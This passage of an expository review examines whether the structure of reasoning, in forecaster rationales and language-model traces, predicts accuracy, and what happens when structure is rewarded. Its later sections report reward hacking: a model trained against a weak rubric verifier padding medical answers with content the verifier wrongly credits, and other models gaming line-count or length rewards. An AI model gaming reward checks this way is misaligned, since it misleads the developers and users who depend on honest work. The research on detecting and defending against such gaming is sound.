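Teamwork produced twice the gain that training did and added about half as many words. The project had chosen superforecasters for their accuracy and then put them in teams, so their figure isn't the effect of a treatment.

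After adjustment for length, training and teamwork also made rationales slightly more like those of accurate forecasters. Teamwork was associated with an increase of 0.08 in dialectical complexity on the seven-point scale, and training with an increase of 0.04. Each added 0.02 to the comparison-class score, a small change on a scale from 0 to 1, although Karvetski and colleagues call the increase after training strong.

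Selecting rationales also weakens the random assignment. In the first year, each original condition had about 200 people, but the four groups in this analysis had only 9 to 26 each, because most participants hadn't written enough. If teams encouraged less motivated people to write, the people left in the team groups would differ from those left in the other groups.

Even if the effects on accuracy are real, the study doesn't show that changes in reasoning produced them. Team members also saw information their colleagues had found, which could improve a forecast without changing how they reasoned. To test this, researchers would need to give two groups of forecasters the same information and teach only one group to weigh opposing views.

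### Judging forecasters on how they reason

The last condition in the table comes close to an experiment on rewarding people for form. In the tournament's fourth year, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*) randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to three rules. The organisers judged one group only on accuracy (outcome accountability), another on how they reasoned and worked (process accountability), and a third on a score that weighted the two equally (hybrid). Everyone received the same training, and the experiment lasted ten months.

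Half of the process score measured activity, including how often people updated their forecasts, how many links and important comments they posted, and how many news stories they opened. The organisers chose these behaviours because they had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years. Forecasters knew the general method but not the exact list. For the other half, forecasters outside the experiment rated how useful each explanation was and how well it applied the training. The score was therefore broader than a count of features, but it did not depend on whether the forecast came true.

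Process accountability led to worse forecasts than outcome accountability. When Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group, the Brier scores were 0.33 for process, 0.30 for hybrid and 0.28 for outcome accountability. These scores run from 0 to 2, and lower is better. For individual forecasters, the difference between process and outcome accountability was small and appeared on only one of two accuracy measures. The groups were similarly accurate at first, but the outcome group was more accurate than the others on later questions.

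This seems to conflict with the small gain for process accountability in the previous table. The estimate in that table combines four years of data and does not directly compare the three rules. The fourth-year averages from Karvetski and colleagues are closer to a direct comparison, although they include only people who wrote enough rationales.

| Trained forecasters, fourth year | Accuracy | Words per rationale |
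|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.01 | 46 |
| Individuals, process accountability | 0.00 | 62 |
| Teams | 0.21 | 54 |
| Teams, process accountability | 0.18 | 73 |

Forecasters held accountable for their process wrote rationales that were more than a third longer, but their forecasts were no more accurate. Readers updated their own forecasts after 10.6% of views of this group's comments, compared with 8.2% for the group held accountable for outcomes. When readers updated, their accuracy improved by about the same amount whichever group had written the comment. Raters also found the process group's comments more useful, but that advantage disappeared after adjustment for length and the number of training concepts the writers said they had used.

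Within each group, forecasters who reported using more of those concepts were more accurate, even though judging people on process gave worse results than judging them on outcomes. Some people may have applied the concepts where they helped, while others may have mentioned them to raise their score.

Feedback could also explain part of the difference. The outcome group received accuracy scores about three times a month. The process group learned what had happened but didn't get a detailed breakdown of its accuracy until the season ended, so it had less help correcting its mistakes. The hybrid group, which received both kinds of feedback, did about as well as the outcome group at the individual level.

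The experiment also can't show whether process accountability is better than no accountability. Forecasters without accountability had a worse combined score (0.41), but the organisers recruited them separately, gave them no training and did not assign them at random. A 2017 dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability*, reports that accountability generally did not improve judgement on very unpredictable or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

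## Experiments that separate form from content

Accurate forecasters weigh opposing views slightly more often, and model traces with fewer abandoned steps are more often right, but these correlations can't show whether the structure contributes to accuracy. With language models, researchers can test this more directly by damaging the content of a trace while preserving its form, or the reverse. In most of these experiments, they alter the traces used for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on worked examples), then measure how well the model answers new questions.

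### Random digits and shuffled steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on altered copies of 4,618 correct mathematical traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They damaged the content by replacing digits at random or removing sentences containing words such as "wait" and "but". To damage the structure, they had a language model split each trace into steps, then shuffled the steps, deleted steps or replaced them with steps from other correct traces. They left the final written-out solution intact in these structural versions.

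The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. Training on the unaltered traces gave 66.3%, and training on an equal number of traces that ended in a wrong answer gave 63.1%. The original model scored 54.2%. (The paper prints 56.7%, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

| Change to the training traces | Smallest dose | Larger dose | Everything changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits (20%, 70%, 100%) | 64.5% | 62.0% | 2.7% |
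| Keyword sentences removed (20%, 50%, 100%) | 62.3% | 65.9% | 63.0% |
| Steps shuffled (33%, 67%, 100%) | 62.3% | 57.2% | 56.1% |
| Steps deleted (33%, 67%, 100%) | 62.3% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Steps replaced (33%, 67%, 100%) | 63.7% | 52.0% | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a reasoning trace matters far more for learning than whether its individual steps are correct. Models trained on shuffled traces learned the vocabulary of reasoning but not its order. Over 92% of their responses opened with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

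"Structure" here means that each step follows from the ones before it, which most structural metrics don't measure. Shuffling leaves the number of steps, hedges and hypotheses unchanged, so a simple count would score the shuffled traces the same as the originals, although a model learns much less from the shuffled ones. Removing every keyword sentence would drastically lower a count of hedges or branching words, but it reduced accuracy by only three points.

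The claim about content is too strong, because the worst result in the table comes from changing content. When 70% of digits are random, the right digit still appears about 37% of the time (the untouched 30%, plus a tenth of the rest), and each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time, so a model can still learn which digit is most likely. It can't do this when all the digits are random. The model's tolerance of random digits may show only that random errors average out.

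Consistent errors do more harm. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) inserted realistic mistakes into solutions to school mathematics problems, usually carrying each mistake through the later steps. A small model's accuracy fell from 43.6% to 13.8% as the share of corrupted solutions in its training data rose to 100%.

### Why wrong answers still teach

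A trace can end in a wrong answer and still consist mostly of sound steps. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason why such traces are useful for training. The other is that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. In the paper's experiments, small models often learned more from a stronger model's wrong-answer traces than from correct solutions written by people. The human solutions also became more useful for training when a language model paraphrased them.

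Correct answers mattered more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The untrained models could hardly solve it. Three small models reached 34% to 38% accuracy after training on correct traces, but 16% to 21% after training on wrong ones.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, repeated the comparison with several Qwen and Llama models. They had a model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, then trained some models on the 22,222 correct attempts and others on the 25,778 wrong ones. On mathematics benchmarks, the models trained on wrong attempts were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on correct ones. Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 13.1% to 34.6% on its training problems after training only on wrong attempts at them. Models also improved about as much when they trained only on problems they could already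 solve. This suggests that the attempts mostly taught them to use existing knowledge in longer, more organised solutions.

Misra and colleagues fine-tuned a model on eight three-line traces, each containing a false sum such as 655 + 115 = 26, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. The model then solved 69.3% of test problems within two attempts, compared with 60.7% after fine-tuning on thousands of correct solutions and 35.0% with no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on eight traces with true sums led to 60.9%. False sums are unlikely to teach more than true ones, so gaps of this size may be due to chance. The scoring also accepted answers only in an exact format, so part of the gain over no fine-tuning may come from learning where to write the answer.

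### A search log from the wrong maze

Even wrong-answer traces are about the right problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, removed that connection too. They trained small models from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before giving the path, the model had to write a log of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly explores the open cell with the lowest value of

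f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. Each entry in the log records a cell and these two numbers, so a program can replay the search and check every entry.

In the "swapped" training set, each maze kept its own correct path but came with the log of a different maze. The table shows how often the models found a valid path through new mazes of the kind they had trained on.

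| Mazes | Trained on paths only | Correct logs | Swapped logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| With randomly placed walls | Not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log, yet they found at least as many paths as the models trained on correct logs. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the logs, accuracy fell at first as the share of swapped logs rose, then recovered. They suggest that consistency among the logs matters more than whether each log matches its maze. A swapped log is still a correct record of a search through some maze, so a new model could learn from it which cells are neighbours and how distances work.

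The benefit of swapped logs did not carry over to a pretrained model. Qwen3-8B reached 99.7% on mazes without loops when trained on paths alone and 98.0% with swapped logs. On a less familiar type of maze, it scored 78.2% with paths alone, 76.6% with swapped logs and 99.3% with correct ones. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results broadly consistent with their main finding because the model solved only 1.3% of the mazes without loops before this training, but training on paths alone improved it just as much.

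### Correct answers with invalid traces

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on artificial school mathematics. A typical problem states how many manatees live in each salt marsh and how many of each organ a manatee has, then asks for the number of organs in one marsh. The trace works out one quantity per sentence. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 21 + 18 = 16. A program checks that every sentence uses the right earlier quantities and correct arithmetic, and that the trace ends with the requested quantity.

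The researchers trained a small new model only on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations, then tested it on harder problems.

| Operations in the problem | 15 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98.8% | 83.3% | 77.8% | 67.8% | 58.0% |
| Share of correct answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 21.4% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. The program could not parse 352 of the traces, and another 14 had faults such as using a quantity before defining it. The remaining 384 had no internal faults and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. In 234 of them, the model made a mistake that happened to give the right value, such as using the wrong quantity when it had the same value as the right one. In another 119, the model later multiplied a wrong value by zero, which removed the error. Arithmetic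 modulo 23 makes both coincidences more common, so the 31.6% would probably be lower with ordinary numbers.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. In some versions, they scrambled the opening sentences of each trace into one unreadable block. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Always answering 0 would score about 15%.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 23 |
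|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 27.8 |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 15.0 |
| Trace from another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 17.7 |

Scrambling 10% of the sentences did no measurable harm, although none of the resulting model's traces was valid. But 10% of a 15-sentence trace is only one or two sentences, and the first sentence can only restate a number from the problem. Scrambling 30% caused a large loss on longer problems, so the results don't show that models can do without readable traces in general.

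### Do the results conflict?

The experiments differ in the model, the traces and the kind of damage. But each included a version with reasoning from other problems and a version with no reasoning before the solution, so they can be compared on that point.

| | Li and colleagues | Valmeekam and colleagues | Puduppully and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | Pretrained, 32 billion parameters | New, 0.38 billion | New, 0.12 billion |
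| Traces | Ordinary prose | Search logs | Sentences in a fixed template |
| Reasoning taken from | Many other problems, step by step | One other maze | One other problem |
| Accuracy compared with training on solutions alone | 5 points lower | 73 points higher | 6 points lower |

The results appear to conflict partly because the experiments damaged the traces in different ways. Li and colleagues mixed steps from many problems, so each step no longer followed from the last, while a swapped maze log is coherent from beginning to end. Both results fit the idea that a model learns from coherent traces, whatever they are about.

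That idea doesn't explain the school mathematics results, where swapped traces were also coherent but did worse than no trace. The difference probably comes from what the tasks require. Puduppully and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar maze has a new layout on the same grid, whereas a harder mathematics problem needs a longer chain of calculations. After training on irrelevant traces, their model could solve nearly every problem of up to four operations, presumably by calculating without writing anything useful down, but it solved only 20% of problems with 15 operations.

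Pretraining also matters, because a large pretrained model can already do arithmetic and so can learn how to organise a solution even from examples with many false sums. A model trained from scratch has to learn both from the same examples. The large advantage of swapped logs over no logs has so far appeared only in maze-solving models trained from scratch, so it is weak evidence about how large reasoning models use their traces.

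Order matters less once a trace is finished. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that models could still extract answers from completed traces whose lines had been shuffled. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' results, because a finished trace contains most of the results the model needs, in any order. Writing a trace is harder because each step has to build on earlier ones. Feng and colleagues showed, by deleting failed branches, that earlier text can affect what a model writes next.

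### Does the answer depend on the trace?

Whether a trace is valid and whether the model relies on it are separate questions. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) introduces two measures of how a trace relates to the answer.

Causal Importance of Reasoning measures how much the model's answer depends on its trace. The researchers cut the trace after k of its T tokens and make the model answer immediately. If pₖ is the probability that the model then gives to its original answer, and p_T is the probability with the full trace, then

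Causal Importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where the sum runs over every cutting point. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are:

JS(p, r) = H((p + r)/2) − (H(p) + H(r))/2

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With logarithms to base 2, a rise in probability from 10% to 95% gives a divergence of 0.62, while a rise from 90% to 95% gives less than 0.01. If the probability stays at 10% for half of the trace and then jumps to 95%, the trace scores 0.31. If the jump comes after the first tenth, the trace scores only 0.06, even if the model needed that tenth to find the answer. A low score can therefore mean that the answer did not depend on the trace, or that the model found the answer early and used the rest of the trace to check it.

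Sufficiency of Reasoning measures whether someone else could get an answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete the answer from the trace wherever it appears word for word. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, then predicts the answer twice, once from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question. The trace scores 1 if the two predictions match and 0 if they don't. A vague trace such as "Rotate the matrix as instructed" will usually score 0, because the judge needs the question to know which matrix to rotate. Neither prediction has to be correct, so a trace that leads clearly to a wrong answer can still score 1.

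Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues used both measures to study reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks. Causal Importance fell on 19 of them and Sufficiency on 17. By the end, Causal Importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

On many tasks, the model seems not to have needed a trace. The researchers trained another copy to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the copy that wrote traces was about 5 points less accurate than the one that answered directly, but on the other tasks it was 18 points more accurate. This supports the interpretation that low scores indicate traces that contributed little to the answers, despite the problem with early answers.

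On eight tasks with scores near zero, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 64 traces from a stronger model, without the final answers. After reinforcement learning, Causal Importance was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the fine-tuning, and Sufficiency was about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Accuracy also rose. Adding either measure to the reward improved both measures without a clear loss of accuracy.

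Reinforcement learning had mixed effects on log validity in the maze experiments. In mazes with randomly placed walls, the accuracy of the model trained on correct logs rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In mazes without loops, that share stayed at 97% to 98%. Rewarding only the answer doesn't always make logs less valid, but it doesn't directly encourage valid ones.

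### Useful for training, unreliable as proof

People choosing training data for a pretrained model have good reason to care whether the steps in a trace follow from one another, perhaps even more than whether the final answer is right. But when judging a single trace, its form is poor evidence of whether it is valid for the problem. For example, a log swapped in from a different maze could get a full score on a structural metric, because its steps still follow from one another.

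Models can also copy a structural feature from their training data without having the ability that feature suggests. Earlier researchers found that models trained on the same kind of school mathematics problems calculated only the quantities a question required, and took this as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem. On 15-operation problems, 40.2% of its traces had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on minimal traces.

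They also changed the question at the end of a problem and left the rest of the text alone. The model trained on minimal traces then included unnecessary steps in 3.7% of correctly answered problems at 20 operations, up from 0.4%. Most of these steps led towards the original question. The model had avoided unnecessary steps partly because its training problems always asked for the last quantity in the chain.

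Checking the content of a trace gives much better evidence of whether the answer is right. On the problems with 23 operations, the model's answer was right 94% of the time when its trace was valid and 32% of the time when it was invalid. That check requires a program that encodes how every quantity in the problem depends on the others, and such a program is rarely available for a patient's symptoms or a political forecast.

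## What happens when structure is rewarded

Most studies so far measured people and models that had no reason to raise a structural score. Once the score decides a grade or serves as a training reward, people and models may find ways to raise it without improving the ability it was meant to reflect. For example, someone with no medical knowledge can pass a script concordance test by answering 0 to every question.

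### When extra hypotheses cost nothing

Suppose a medical school gives one point for every plausible diagnosis in a student's note, with no penalty for extra ones. Half the students have read widely, so they list more diagnoses and more often put the right one first. Then someone passes round a sheet with six plausible diagnoses for each common complaint, and everyone copies it.

| | Points before | Points after | Right diagnosis first, before and after |
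|---|---|---|---|
| Well-read students | 4 | 6 | 70% |
| Other students | 2 | 6 | 50% |
| Average | 3 | 6 | 60% |

The average score doubles, but the diagnoses are no better. At first, the count predicted accuracy only because wide reading produced both. The count no longer distinguishes the two groups. If only the weaker students had used the sheet, they would have outscored the others by 6 to 4 and the correlation would have reversed. Checking that each diagnosis is plausible wouldn't help, because all six are plausible.

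A reward does less harm when improving the ability itself is the easiest way to raise the score. The students in this example would have studied more if the sheet had not been so much easier.

A language model can drift towards longer lists without any intention to cheat. The three training studies in this section all use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several responses to the same question. Each response gets an advantage:

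advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If four notes on one patient list 2, 2, 3 and 5 diagnoses and the reward is the count, their advantages are about −0.8, −0.8, 0 and +1.6. The model therefore learns to write more like the note with 5 diagnoses, whether or not that note put the right diagnosis first.

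### Nonsense essays with top marks

Automated essay scoring had this problem long before language models. E-rater, a program from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), scores essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, alongside a human reader. ETS weights the program's measurements so that the total matches human scores as closely as possible. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, explains that the program scores vocabulary by the length and rarity of the words, and organisation and development by the number and length of an essay's parts. Perelman compares this to judging how well read people are by the books in their house, a method that stops working when people buy books to look well read.

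In 2014, Perelman and three students at MIT and Harvard built BABEL in four weekly meetings. The program turns one to three keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay. Perelman submitted 38 of its essays to an ETS practice site, which scored them from 1 to 6. Sixteen got a 6, including one with the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Fourteen of the sixteen had between 950 and 999 words. Other companies' programs also gave BABEL high marks. Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper* reports that one of them, MY Access!, gave it 5.4 out of 6.

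These essays would not have earned a 6 on the real GRE, because when the human reader's score and the program's differ, a second person reads the essay and the program's score no longer counts.

The test makers responded with a detector for BABEL essays, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). For the study, two ETS researchers and a colleague generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5, and none of its existing warnings went off. The 2016 version gave somewhat lower scores on three of the five writing tasks, but Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that these scores were still much too high.

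Their detector used e-rater's own measurements and made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays. BABEL's vocabulary was so unusual that its scores on one measure did not overlap with those of real essays. E-rater's scoring did not catch this because it adds up weighted measurements, so an extremely high value simply raises the score. Out of 434,656 real student essays, the detector flagged only 90 according to the paper's table (the abstract gives 76, the figure for one task). Human readers had given all but one of these a 1 or marked them unscorable.

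Perelman objects that the detector is unnecessary, since no student can run BABEL in an exam room. But students can memorise rare words and pad their paragraphs. Readers at Brooklyn College once found a batch of placement essays that all repeated "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order in every paragraph. A program that counts connecting words would have rewarded the repetition.

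The evidence on what students could gain this way is mixed. In an earlier ETS experiment, replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms left 80% to 90% of scores unchanged, though that is at most ten words in a 200-word essay. ETS researchers also found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human readers did. They suggested that one reason might be coaching schools that have students memorise long passages.

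Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated Essays*, found limitations in how e-rater and similar systems score essays written by language models, and called for new features that capture deeper thinking. A language model that reads an essay for meaning should be harder to fool with talk of pendulums, but training against such a scorer can expose subtler mistakes.

### Training against a rubric

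Developers often use rubrics as training rewards in subjects such as medicine, where a program can't easily check the answer. In Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI studied what this does to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each question had its own rubric with weighted criteria. A verifier, a language model that checks criteria during training, decided which ones each response met. The reward was

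reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

with all weights counted as positive. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for a fact about blood volume in pregnancy, 3 for advice to see a doctor and 2 for making no false statements. A response that includes the fact and the advice but also makes a false statement gets 8/10, or 0.8.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more advanced judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the same responses against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and computed

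exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three judges reject / weight of all new credits

| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

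By the end of training with the weak verifier, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of the new credits in medicine and three quarters in science. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in medicine, so the problem was not limited to the smallest model.

Part of the rise could be noise. A model that has stopped improving still gains and loses a few credits at random, and a weak verifier gets many borderline cases wrong. But the total scores also fell after first improving. In medicine, the panel's reward for the model trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the verifier's own reward kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate test with doctor-written criteria, the same model rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and fell back to 0.277. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Even with the weak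 verifier, the model ended better than it started on both measures, so it had learned something useful before the gaming set in.

The researchers collected 53,447 credits that the panel had rejected and used a language model to explain why the verifier was wrong. The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The examples below are invented.

| Verifier's error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
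| Credits a criterion when only part of it is met | 36.0% | The rubric asks for a drug and its dose. The response names only the drug. |
| Treats something unstated as if it were stated | 34.6% | The rubric asks why a scan is necessary. The response only recommends the scan. |
| Accepts something related but imprecise | 29.4% | The rubric asks for raised troponin. The response mentions "blood tests". |

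The verifiers already had instructions to reject a criterion if any required part was missing. The weak verifier made about seven times as many such errors as the strong one, but the different kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. A better verifier therefore makes fewer of these errors but does not eliminate any one kind.

### When the rubric itself is incomplete

The most important result for structural metrics comes from the strong verifier, which applied the rubric fairly accurately. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three advanced judges compare medical answers from the original and trained models. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

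The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics largely explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that a response meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Over training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the share of safety-disclaimer criteria that answers met rose from 26% to 60%. Answers did not improve on the criteria about avoiding errors and unwanted content.

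Longer answers contained more false claims mainly because they contained more claims. Among answers to the same question from different stages of training, those that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false was not higher (−0.01). Whether such an answer is worse depends on the reader. The true claims don't help a patient who acts on a false one, but a doctor looking for ideas might prefer the longer list.

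Some of the preference for the original model among the judges without the rubric comes from their instructions. These based the marks for factual correctness on the number of false claims, and required a long list with several errors to score below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. The conflict was also milder on HealthBench, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Doctors comparing the answers would provide better evidence. Still, all three judges' ratings rose for completeness and fell for conciseness, and the change in length doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

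### Paying for three lines of thinking

Rewarding structure doesn't always lead to obvious padding. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write 50 small scoring programs and used each one to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on school mathematics problems. The most successful program gives one point for each non-empty line in the model's thinking, up to three points, and deducts a point if the thinking section is missing.

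The model trained with this reward solved 64.9% of 1,319 test problems, compared with 43.8% for a model trained only on the three basic rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, which every other run also used. The reward seems easy to game, since three lines of nonsense would earn it in full. The model wrote an average of 6.1 lines, twice the number needed for the full reward. Correct responses had more lines than wrong ones (6.5 vs. 5.5), and a larger share of their lines contained a calculation (63% vs. 51%). Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that the model wasn't simply padding.

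That seems right, but the audit compares only correct and wrong responses from the trained model. It doesn't include how many lines the model wrote before training, so it can't show how much the reward changed the line count. The reward also stops growing after three lines, which leaves little incentive to pad further. In the medical rubrics, by contrast, each extra fact could increase the reward.

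The gain in accuracy is also hard to attribute to better reasoning. A response counted as wrong if its answer wasn't in the required format, and one combination of rewards scored nine points higher when the researchers accepted answers in any format. They don't report the equivalent score for the model with only the basic rewards, so some of the 21-point difference could be due to formatting. They also used the test problems to rank the 50 programs, so the top program may have come first partly by luck, although a gap of 21 points is too large for luck alone.

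### Rewarding attention to the evidence

CEDAR-GRPO, the method that Salimi and colleagues developed, trains models in abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for a set of observations. Its reward has three equal parts:

reward = (correctness + coverage + directionality) / 3

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Coverage is the share of details in the question that the trace connects to its chosen explanation. Directionality is 1 if the trace goes from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it starts with an assumed explanation and works back, and 0.5 if it does some of each. A judge model scores coverage and directionality.

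The researchers trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 11 tasks they had not trained on, including medical questions, murder mysteries and debugging code. CEDAR-GRPO beat both the original models and versions trained only on correctness in every case. The average gain was 7.4 percentage points over the original models and 2.7 over correctness-only training. The largest gain was 30.8 points on the murder mysteries, of which correctness-only training produced 30.0 and the extra rewards added 0.8.

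The researchers examined the traces of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, in more detail. The first four measures in the table are average counts per trace.

| | Before training | Correctness only | CEDAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| Backtracking | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Alternatives ruled out | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| Uncertainty markers | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.37 |
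| Coverage (rewarded) | 33.1% | 39.1% | 52.9% |
| Directionality (rewarded) | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Average accuracy | 46.8% | 50.6% | 54.1% |

Branching and backtracking rose although the reward counted neither. Salimi and colleagues deliberately left backtracking and uncertainty markers out of the reward because a model could easily produce fake corrections and empty hedges. The higher counts might reflect better reasoning, but longer traces would also raise them, and the table doesn't adjust for length. An increase in branching can't be essential to the accuracy gains, since correctness-only training raised accuracy while branching fell slightly.

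The rewarded measures have weaknesses of their own. The judge's instructions list "Given these observations..." as a sign of good directionality, so a model might raise its score by opening with that phrase. The instructions also lower the directionality score when an argument starts from an explanation and checks what it predicts, as when a doctor writes "If this were a torn aorta, the blood pressure would differ between the arms". Such arguments are useful, and the branching measure gives credit for comparing the predictions of two diagnoses.

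The accuracy results don't depend on the judge, so they are good evidence that the two process rewards helped these models. They don't show that rewarding structure is safe without an answer key, because both this study and the one on lines of thinking rewarded correct answers throughout. The medical rubrics, by contrast, were used where there was no single answer to check.

### Which defences work?

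Requiring each element to be valid is the most direct defence against gaming, and Mahmoud and colleagues provide good evidence that it reduces the problem. With the strong verifier, the panel rejected far fewer of the new credits, and the gains on HealthBench lasted. But an answer can still get worse even when each of its elements is valid. Similarly, in the study by Cabral and colleagues, GPT-4 had both the highest rubric scores and the most responses with incorrect reasoning.

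A penalty for surplus elements changes the incentive to pad. If a diagnosis earns one point when it is right and loses c points when it is wrong, adding one with probability p of being right raises the expected score only if

p > c / (1 + c)

With no penalty for wrong diagnoses, every diagnosis is worth adding. With a penalty of a quarter of a point, a diagnosis is worth adding only if its probability is above 20%, and with a penalty of a full point, only if it is above 50%. But a doctor should often mention a torn aorta at a probability of 5%, and a penalty of more than about 0.05 points would discourage that, so dangerous conditions would need to be scored separately.

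There is little evidence on such penalties, and some attempts have gone badly. One of the 50 programs that Ahmadi and colleagues tested gave a large bonus for correct answers with at most 30 words of thinking. The model learned to guess after writing almost nothing, and its accuracy fell to 3.0%. Another program penalised thinking outside a range of 100 to 400 characters, and accuracy fell to 9.4%. The medical study didn't test whether giving more weight to avoiding errors would have helped.

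Rewarding both form and outcomes has the best evidence for improving accuracy, but how the two are combined matters. Under the CEDAR-GRPO formula, a wrong answer with perfect coverage and directionality scores 0.67, while a right answer with neither scores only 0.33. One of the programs that Ahmadi and colleagues tested avoids this by giving a correct answer 2 points, or up to 4 if the thinking includes calculations, and a wrong answer never more than 0. Judging human forecasters on both process and accuracy also led to better combined forecasts than judging them on process alone. All of these methods require a known outcome.

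Leaving a metric out of training, or keeping its criteria secret, preserves its value as a check. In the medical study, showing the original model the rubric along with the question raised its panel reward from 0.25 to 0.75 without any training. Secrecy is harder to maintain in exams for people. Perelman argues that coaching companies know which features e-rater favours, so richer students can pay to learn them while others believe the official advice to focus on critical thinking. Even a metric left out of training can change along with the rewarded metrics, as branching did in CEDAR-GRPO.

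Auditing with independent judges exposed the problem in the medical study. Judges need to assess each answer as a whole as well as against the rubric, since those that used only the rubric preferred the trained model. Their judgments also need to be checked against those of people. On criteria that experts had marked, the strong verifier and the panel members agreed with the experts about equally well, with macro-F1 scores of about 80. Some of the credit that the strong verifier gave and the panel rejected may therefore have been deserved.

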